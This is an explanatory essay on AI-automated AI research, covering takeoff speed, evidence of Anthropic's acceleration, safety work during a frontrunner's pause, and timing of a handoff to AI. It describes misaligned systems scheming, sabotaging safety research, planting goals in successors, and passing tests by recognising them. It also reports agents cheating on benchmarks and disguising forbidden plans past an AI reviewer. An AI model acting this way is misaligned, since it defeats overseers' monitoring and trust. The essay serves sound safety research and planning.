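### Arguments for a fast or a gradual transition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the speed depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving a system and how strongly the system resists improvement. He called these optimisation power and recalcitrance:

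rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

At first, people do nearly all the work of improving the system. Once the system does most of that work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, stays constant, its intelligence then grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows even faster.

Bostrom's categories were more extreme than the columns above. His fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries. A lead of a few weeks could be decisive in a takeoff that lasts days, but over decades many projects would go through the transition together. In the moderate case, the result depends on how the lead compares with the length of the transition. In the fast column, a thousandfold gain takes ten months, so a six-month lead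 is more than half of that time. In the slow column, the same gain takes ten years, and a six-month lead is a twentieth of it.

Researchers have more recently modeled whether better software alone could drive such an acceleration, on a fixed number of chips. The answer depends largely on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In a simple version, let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the pace of research, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

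Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If r is 2, the next three take about 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If r is 1, every doubling takes four months. If r is 0.5, the next two take 8 and 16 months, and the acceleration fades even though AI does all the research, so full automation alone is not enough for an explosion.

Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at Forethought, thinks an explosion is a real possibility. He estimates that only dozens of top researchers produce today's biggest innovations, whereas a company with equally good AI systems could run thousands or millions of copies. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, one of his estimates is a thousandfold leap in capabilities within one year. At that rate, capabilities would double about every 1.2 months, and a four-month lead would make the frontrunner's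 systems ten times as capable as the follower's. Transformer also cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that puts the possible speed-up at 2 to 20 times.

Forethought links the speed of the transition to its date. AI could improve its own software, chip design or chip production. Better software can speed up research quickly, whereas chip production takes much longer to expand, and the faster feedback loops will probably be automated first. Full automation of AI research is therefore more likely to set off a rapid, software-driven acceleration if it arrives soon. If it arrives in the 2040s, progress will probably be slower and more companies and countries will have had time to prepare.

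The futurist Ramez Naam expects a more gradual transition. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects progress that would be very fast for almost any other technology. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

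Some research tasks may also resist automation for a long time, which could slow down everything else. As Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out, an AI system may soon do all of a programmer's coding but still be unable to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. But it is hard to predict which tasks will resist automation. Designing new algorithms seemed relatively hard to automate until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve started doing it.

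Experts generally take a fast transition seriously. In a 2025 survey, 23 of 25 experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). They were asked what could happen, so this isn't a forecast. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. A company may therefore have to plan its pause without knowing which column of the table applies.

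### How much AI speeds up AI development today

Public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but not how much it helps its developer build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring this help requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. Most of the available evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude had reached this level for 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It had reached at least AL3, where it does large parts of a task under close direction, for more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic found no area where Claude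 had reached AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI rate AI's work, and there is no standard method for comparing the results with other companies'. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people still do the slowest ones, the next model may arrive only slightly earlier.

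Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for speed at the point where AI help makes capabilities improve twice as fast. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) still accepted the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's own evidence too thin to support it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's central estimate there was just below two, and that it considered it plausible that it had already passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

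METR's November report is the most thorough outside study so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. They concluded that the company was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

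Most of this is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thinks this could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

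The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on everything else. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster than it was. METR also says its estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress even more.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted so long. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The public can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning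 behind it.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, cites other objections from sceptics. They point to the lack of published data, and some add that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. That answers part of the objection, but a company can also buy chips for experiments and for running its AI researchers.

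Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them much more than these figures suggest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person doesn't translate directly into a gain for the company. Under Greenblatt's formula, which includes a 25 percent loss from the shortage of chips, employees only need to work four times faster for an overall speed-up of 1.9 times. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but either the staff overestimate their gains or the bottlenecks are more severe than Greenblatt assumed.

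On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A doubled pace is not an explosion, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still double the speed of progress without making it accelerate further. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

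The acceleration's effect on Anthropic's lead is harder to determine, because METR studied no other company. Public models don't settle the question either. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own acceleration shows clearly only when its unreleased models are included, and its competitors may have unreleased models too. If only Anthropic has doubled its pace, a follower still moving at the old pace would need eight months to repeat Anthropic's last four months of progress. If its competitors doubled their pace at about the same time, a follower that used to be four months behind is now two months behind.

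## The safety work that has to fit into the window

How much safety work a company can do in a four-month pause depends heavily on what it did beforehand. If it has already built its tests for misalignment, it can spend the pause running them and fixing the problems they reveal. If it still has to build them, the pause may end before it learns anything it can act on.

The work has six parts, listed here in roughly the order in which a company would need them:

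| Work | What a company can do beforehand | What needs the advanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Isolate computers, limit access, protect methods | Find out whether the system itself can break the defences |
| Tests for misalignment | Build tests and try them on current models | Run them, and check whether the system can tell a test from real use |
| Studies of deliberately misaligned models | Train flawed models and see whether the tests catch them | Repeat this with models as capable as the new system |
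| Training changes | Develop methods and collect data | Retrain the system and test it again |
| Checks on AI-written research | Set rules for keeping records, and practise on today's AI-written research | Check the research that the system produces |
| Preparation for handoff | Decide what evidence would justify it | Gather that evidence |

Security comes first because a thief who copies the system can use it without any of the later safety work. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warns that the security measures a company will want when AI takes over its research may take a few years to develop, although they don't feel urgent yet. He also expects building the tests for a safeguard to take at least as much work as designing the safeguard.

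Researchers can check their tests by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the tests catch it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) recommends a demanding version, in which the people who build the flawed model know every test it will face and try to get it past all of them. If they succeed, the tests need improvement, but the company learns less if they fail, because a model could be misaligned in many ways that nobody thought to build.

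The company then changes its training to fix what the tests found. Once AI systems do much of this research, people also have to check the systems' work. The handoff comes last because it relies on everything else, and people have to judge separately when the evidence is good enough for it.

### Plans for longer and shorter windows

In 2024, Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published a checklist of 25 goals. Nineteen are for the period before AI can replace people in every remote job. They include better security, tests for dangerous abilities, preparations for a pause, and interpretability, which is research into what a model is doing internally. The other six are for the period when such AI exists but is not yet far more capable than people. Bowman thinks that by the end of that period developers must have solved the core of alignment, or a problem almost as hard,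 largely with the help of AI that does research about as well as people do. He lists no goals for the time after that, because he expects the most important decisions to have been made by then.

A critic of the checklist objected that it doesn't name any research likely to produce such a solution, and proposed a smaller target. Developers would aim for AI systems roughly as capable as top human experts and trustworthy enough for people to defer to, then wait several years before building anything much smarter. This makes the technical work easier, but somebody has to hold back every competitor for those years, which a company with a six-month lead can't do.

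Hobbhahn wrote his plan for a company that expects to build AI as good as its top researchers by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. His two minimum conditions are that nobody can steal the model and that the first AI system to greatly speed up safety research isn't successfully scheming, meaning secretly working towards its own goals. His essential measures are strong security, better tests, a deeper understanding of scheming, and AI systems whose written reasoning people can read and trust. Companies would also monitor their AI systems closely and limit the harm an untrustworthy one could do. He puts interpretability and better alignment training in a second tier.

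Readable reasoning could make AI more expensive to run. Hobbhahn would accept twice the running cost in ordinary use and up to five times the cost in high-stakes use. He admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not be willing to pay the extra cost either.

In his scenario, the first trustworthy AI system does 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year. But if people had to do even 1 percent of that research without AI help, that part would take a year.

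*Putting up Bumpers* proposes catching and correcting misalignment without first understanding how to prevent it. The company audits a model several times during training, using many different methods. If an audit finds a warning sign, researchers look for the cause in the training data, training logs and earlier versions of the model. They then go back to a point before the problem arose, change the training and try again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, or until the same failure has returned so often that they need another plan. Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7, when it found a partly trained version cheating on coding tasks and partly corrected the problem by adjusting the training.

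The danger is that the company keeps retraining until it gets a model that its tests can't catch. Anthropic thinks that excellent and varied tests might survive thousands of rounds, whereas with only two or three tests even a handful of rounds could end in failure. To see why the number of tests matters, suppose that each test misses half of all misaligned models, independently of the others. The chance that a misaligned model passes every test is:

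with two tests: 0.5² = 25 percent

with six tests: 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 percent

If retraining never fixes the underlying problem, the chance that a misaligned model gets through at least once in five rounds is about 76 percent with two tests and 8 percent with six. Tests that share a blind spot would do worse, and catching the model every time over thousands of rounds would take much better tests.

The plans that allow less time also rely less on understanding why a model behaves well. Bowman hoped that interpretability would provide some of the strongest evidence of safety. Hobbhahn assumes that no major interpretability breakthrough will come in time, and *Putting up Bumpers* uses interpretability as one detector among several. This is sensible when time is short, but it leaves a company with less evidence about whether a model that passes every test is safe.

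### Work that can only come last

However early a company starts, it can't do all of its safety work in advance. Steven Byrnes, in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, uses "endgame safety" for work that people have to do just before powerful AI exists, or even afterwards. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.) His simplest example is software bugs, since nobody can check code that hasn't been written. He expects that researchers will also discover some things about AGI that matter more than bugs only while they are building it.

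Byrnes thinks people are wrong to conclude from this that we should reach the endgame quickly so that the real work can begin. He argues that the endgame will come anyway, and that hurrying only loses the research people could have done in the meantime. He also thinks it's wrong to conclude that safety researchers should save their resources for the endgame. They will know more about how AGI works by then, but they'll also be extremely short of time, and much of the remaining work will be serial.

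Several kinds of work are slow for this reason. New concepts can take years to develop, and experts may take years more to accept them. Complex research tools need repeated rounds of building and testing. A company that hires many people at once has to take less experienced ones and train them. If researchers conclude that the whole approach to building AI was wrong, there won't be time to start again.

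One of Byrnes' readers countered that an earlier endgame might be better if safety-minded companies hold a larger share of the most capable AI now than they will later. In this reader's example, about a third of automated research goes to safety if the endgame starts immediately, but only about an eighth if it starts two years later, when less careful companies have caught up. Another reader agreed with Byrnes but pointed out that safety research needs some progress in capabilities, since researchers would eventually have run out of useful things to study if AI had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a reason to put off work that people can already do.

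The worst case for a short lead is a late discovery that forces a company to rebuild its system. Nate Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* lists 17 kinds of discovery that could do this. Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote it in 2017 about an invented company that could have an AI improving itself within a year if it ignored the consequences.

In one of his examples, the company wants an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but the system's thoughts are too opaque for any program to classify. In another, the company stops the system from thinking about how to deceive people, and the system can then no longer ask its programmers useful questions. A third system turns out to be easy to trick or blackmail, and protecting it takes many months of redesign and retraining. Making a system more capable can also cause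 problems, because parts of it that used to balance each other no longer do.

Soares expects finding such a problem to be only part of the work. Removing its symptoms is usually much easier than fixing the cause, and can stop the warnings without making the system safe. He also thinks solving a problem in a small test model is much easier than solving it in a large system without breaking anything else.

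He later added that the list was narrow and consisted of the first things that came to mind. He worries more that a company might see clear signs that its AI wants to kill everyone and have no idea how to change this. According to the introduction to the list, a safety-minded project needs more than a year of lead, which is longer than any lead in Greenblatt's Plan C.

Some items on the list look less relevant today. Soares imagined programmers who could give their system a goal only through rewards and huge amounts of data, whereas people now give AI systems goals in ordinary language. Hobbhahn says that training on human feedback has worked better than he had expected around 2020, and that people can read much of the reasoning of current systems. But a model that follows instructions in tests may still have other aims, and its written reasoning may not reflect why it acts as it does.

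*Putting up Bumpers* and Soares differ most on how long a repair takes. In Anthropic's easy cases, researchers correct the scoring of one training task or remove a batch of badly labelled data. Soares expects months of redesign. If each round of repair, retraining and testing takes two weeks, a four-month pause allows eight rounds, but if each takes three months, it allows only one. Anthropic concedes that alignment could be enormously slow and expensive. Its plan would then work only if competitors and regulators left it enough time.

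### Experiments on AI doing safety research

AI may be able to do much of this work faster than people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a similar problem when they train AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days testing existing methods and closed 23 percent of the performance gap that the weak supervision had left. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents had closed 97 percent of it, at a cost of about $18,000.

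A larger experiment followed in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open-weight model, and carried it out in about half an hour on one chip. The agents shared their results and built on one another's methods.

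Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method couldn't score well by improving results on only one benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.

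The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. They didn't carry over when the agents worked with only one benchmark, which is a good reason to build many different tests before a pause begins.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to the results.

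The contest favored the agents. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either damaged the model's abilities or produced no overall improvement, so the agents had very little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

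The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied the benchmarks' format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported as results came from these attempts, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

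In the part of the study closest to a real pause, a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is impressive for two and a half days of work. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart on Epoch AI's index, or about seven weeks of progress, so the result is weak evidence about a much larger gap.

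AI agents did much worse when they had to answer a research question without a benchmark to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model is used to. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work.

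Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, with hardly any technical help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the researchers' survey beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

The agents lacked judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. AI reviewers found many of the problems that the human authors later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on. Both finished with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent.

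Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had done the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model doesn't explain their opposite results. Chen and colleagues had already decided what would count as progress, which was the part Kirgis' agents found hardest. If a company decides this before its pause, its AI systems can start work immediately, but it can't decide this in advance for failures that nobody has thought of yet.

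Neither study tested whether AI researchers can find hidden misalignment in systems more capable than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues studied the quality of research, while Chen and colleagues worked on failures that already have tests. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made larger models better at recognising tests, but a system that already behaves well only in tests could score as well as an honest one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the experiment didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A company that makes a model safe during its pause and then resumes capability training would need to know this.

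AIs doing safety research could also mislead a company without meaning to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of tasks with no clear standard of success, and that people judging this work can approve it when it is wrong. The errors may be systematic, and they can arise in a single result or when many results are combined into an overall judgement. For example, twenty AI-written reports could all look sound but share one mistaken assumption about what a test measures. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI on tasks that are easier to check and hope that its good work carries over to harder ones, or find better ways to judge the hard tasks, perhaps by dividing them into smaller parts. Both approaches are still open research problems.

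### Which research AI will speed up first

If AI speeds up capability research years before it speeds up safety research, a company will enter its pause with very capable systems and most of the safety work still to do. The pause would let safety research catch up inside the company, but its competitors' systems would keep improving faster than before.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares two futures. In one, capability research becomes ten times faster in 2030 but alignment research doesn't until 2032, and safety falls far behind in those two years. In the other, safety research speeds up first, while capability research still has to wait for more computing power.

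To judge which is more likely, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five areas of safety research and five areas of capability research on seven factors, such as how much creativity they require and how easily researchers can tell they are making progress. A higher score means that AI is likely to speed up the area sooner. Capability research averages 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, but tests of dangerous abilities score 5.93, ahead of research on improving the main stage of model training, at 5.37. Whether AI speeds up safety or capability research first may therefore depend heavily on which areas are compared.

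One forecaster produced these ratings with about a week's work, combining personal judgements with those of AI models. The averages depend heavily on two factors that nearly cancel out. Clear feedback favours capability research by about 1.2 points, and the shortage of computing power favours safety research by about 1.1. If the shortage of computing power counted twice as much, the averages would be nearly tied, at 6.0 and 5.9. The forecast is more useful as a list of the factors that matter than as evidence about which side will win.

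People disagree even about whether some factors favor safety research or capability research. One commenter expected capability research to slow down once AI systems can do tasks that take hours but still fail at tasks that take months, because improvement on such long tasks takes a long time to measure. The commenter thought many areas of safety research could still make progress with short tasks. Chen and colleagues have almost the opposite worry, that safety may improve more slowly than capability. They could test hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour of training, but some dangerous failures may appear only after an AI system has worked independently for days.

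So far, AI has sped up both capabilities and safety research where the work has a clear score. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an AI research agent that AI had repeatedly rewritten matched or beat a version developed by people on four outside benchmarks. Some of its largest gains came in weather forecasting, a kind of problem not used to choose the rewrites. Chen and colleagues' agents did something similar for ten safety problems. Neither result suggests that all safety research must lag behind, but both depended on having a score to improve.

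Conceptual research, such as working out what a safe system would have to be like or whether an argument for its safety is sound, usually has no such score. If an AI reviewer finds a missing step in such an argument, a person can easily check that finding, but if it finds none, the person has to go through the whole argument to know whether the reviewer is right, and may overlook a gap that the reviewer also missed.

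Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), hopes to get around this by first having AI do a huge amount of the work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. The results could then help people automate the conceptual work safely. But in a discussion of the essay, Carlsmith accepted that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, and said that holding back capabilities would be extremely important even if his plan worked. A commenter also doubted that experimental and conceptual research are so separate, since ordinary experimental science depends on conceptual progress. If so, AI may make subtle mistakes even in the work that Carlsmith wants it to do first.

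Companies can influence the order by funding better tests, writing detailed research proposals for AI to carry out, and giving safety researchers a new model for a month before anyone uses it for capability research. That month comes out of the company's lead. It would take up a sixth of a six-month lead, but more than half of a seven-week one.

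## Choosing when to pause and when to go on

If a company uses part of its lead for an early pause, it has less time left for a later one. If it pauses too early, its AI systems will be of little help with the safety work, but if it waits too long, they may be too capable for people to supervise. Once it has paused, it has to decide when to resume, usually without knowing how close its competitors are.

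### A roadmap for Plan C

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked through these decisions in a 2026 roadmap. It accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, with the United States and China both acting to slow it down. The roadmap covers Plan C, a much less cooperative scenario in which one company is 1 to 12 months ahead. Its leaders are willing to slow down for several months to lower the risk of an AI takeover, but they still lean towards pressing on. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft. It describes what they recommend, and they expect real companies to act much less reasonably.

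The roadmap starts with a preparation phase, in which AI is too weak to be a major danger by itself or to speed up safety work much. This phase ends when AI helps a company's researchers as much as tripling their working speed would. Anthropic may already have reached that point, since Greenblatt's formula converts METR's rough estimate of the company's progress into a nearly fourfold increase in staff speed.

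The company then keeps improving its systems while using them heavily for safety research. By now they are capable enough that scheming is a serious concern. The company pauses when the systems could in principle take over both AI research and the related safety work. This threshold depends only on their capabilities, and the company uses the pause to find out whether it can trust them and to try to make them trustworthy. The pause ends with the handoff, while the company still has some of its lead left.

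The main reason for waiting so long is that better AI systems are better helpers. In one of the roadmap's estimates, safety research speeds up less than capability research does:

safety speed-up = (speed-up of capability researchers)^0.6

If AI makes capability researchers three times faster, safety research becomes 1.9 times faster, and a four-month pause produces about eight months' worth of safety work. If capability researchers become fifteen times faster, safety research becomes 5.1 times faster, and the same pause produces about twenty months' worth. Larsen guesses, with great uncertainty, that capability researchers will be 5 to 100 times faster when the pause should begin. A four-month pause would then produce between ten months' and five years' worth of safety work. The upper figure is probably too high, because Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind capability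 research at high speeds. During the pause, researchers would also be studying systems much more like the ones they eventually have to trust.

By the same reasoning, a company might want to wait even longer. But people have to understand the AI systems' research before they can rely on it, and smarter systems would spend much of their time waiting for people to do so. Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, estimates that systems about as capable as top human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people. If people need several months to check the work, systems faster than that would save little time. More capable systems are also more likely to be scheming.

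### Reasons to pause earlier

Pausing late means relying for months on powerful systems that may be misaligned. Until the handoff, the company depends on control, meaning measures that prevent harm even if an AI system tries to cause it, such as close monitoring and limited access. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that a misaligned system would secretly plant its own goals in the successors it helps design. Their next concern is that it would sabotage the safety research, perhaps so subtly that the company hands off to a system that has tricked it.

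If control stops working before the systems reach the threshold, the company has a good reason to pause sooner. Greenblatt and Larsen would still accept some extra risk at this stage to save time for the handoff, which they consider more dangerous. This is one of the more debatable parts of the roadmap, because the company would be accepting a risk now for a benefit it gets only if control holds.

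A company with an unusually long lead could stop early and again at the threshold. Poor security can also favour an early slowdown. If Chinese developers depend mainly on stolen American models and methods, slowing American progress slows them too, so the delay barely shortens the American lead. American companies might then slow to the pace China could manage alone, without ever fully stopping.

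### The reserve and the chance of success

After the handoff, the AI systems still need time to make their successors safe while competitors catch up. Redwood Research thinks they probably have a more than 90 percent chance of managing this with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, if the handoff itself went well. It also expects that nobody will know at the time how much of the lead needs to be kept in reserve.

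The 90 percent figure applies only to the last step. If the company has a 40 percent chance of handing off to suitable systems, its overall chance of succeeding this way is about 36 percent. Greenblatt and Larsen write that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of their plan. The lead is too short for the company to become confident in its systems, and the company would sometimes go ahead despite a substantial risk because its competitors seem more dangerous.

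Supervising every step can take more time than a short lead allows. Suppose that a follower is three months behind, and that making much more capable AI safe would take people 25 to 125 years of research. The AI systems would have to do that research 100 to 500 times faster than people, which is impossible if they keep stopping to explain themselves. An early handoff gives them time to do the research, but it also lets misaligned systems do as they like. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how well the company can tell that its systems are aligned, and on whether human-level judgement is enough for the work.

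### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also recommends a late pause, but he reaches that conclusion by weighing the danger of AI against the deaths that happen while people wait for it. He counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine could keep their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once.

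If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy when:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40, and therefore risk < 97 percent

This surprising threshold comes from the very large potential benefit and from leaving out future generations. Bostrom omits them deliberately and plans to consider them in later work. If they count, extinction is a far greater loss, and much longer delays can be worthwhile.

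He then lets people choose when to launch. Waiting a year costs them about a 2.5 percent chance of dying, but safety work lowers the risk of the launch. The best moment comes when that risk has fallen to:

launch risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

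| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting isn't worth the deaths when safety work makes almost no progress, and people don't have to wait long when progress is very fast. But even the shortest delay in the table is longer than any lead in the roadmap. Bostrom's calculation doesn't include a competitor, so his decision-maker can wait as long as seems worthwhile.

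In a more elaborate version, the pace of safety work varies. Before the most capable systems exist, researchers can study only their predecessors. Once those systems exist, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, followed by a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. The best pause is often a few months or a few years. In many cases it is also worth developing the most capable systems quickly to reach the windfall sooner. Bostrom sums up this policy of hurrying and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

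The windfall is an assumption, and much depends on it. If Soares is right that serious flaws take many months of redesign to fix, the first weeks with the real system might bring mostly bad news. The case for hurrying beforehand also depends on Bostrom's hopes for medicine. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would extend life can still agree with Greenblatt and Larsen that a company should save its pause for when its AI systems are most useful.

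### Letting tests decide

Bostrom's last version is the most useful for a company, because it replaces a fixed launch date with a rule for responding to evidence. Nobody knows the new system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and the developers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The chance that the system fails the test equals its current risk.

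The average risk is 40 percent just before the first test. The developers should lower their estimate to about 24 percent if the system passes and raise it to about 64 percent if it fails. They launch after enough passes and keep working after failures. Bostrom notes that such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The tests have no value if the people in charge won't change their plans when a system fails.

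All of this assumes that dangerous systems fail the test more often than safe ones. If a dangerous system can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it passes as often as a safe one. The estimated chance that the system is dangerous should then stay at 40 percent after a pass, but developers who trusted the test would lower it to 24 percent.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help. Development may move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. Chips and methods may continue to improve, so progress is explosive when the pause ends. A temporary halt could also turn into a permanent ban.

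Most of these dangers come from pauses that governments impose. Bostrom considers a voluntary pause by the frontrunner relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a company that keeps buying chips during its pause could still cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it resumes, which would leave it less time to react to problems in the next system.

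### Pausing with an uncertain lead

Suppose a company thinks its lead is equally likely to be 3, 6 or 9 months. It would be a mistake to plan as if the lead were exactly the average of six months. The company would still be ahead after a two-month pause in all three cases, after a five-month pause in two, and after an eight-month pause in only one. Whenever it stays ahead, it has at least one month of its lead left.

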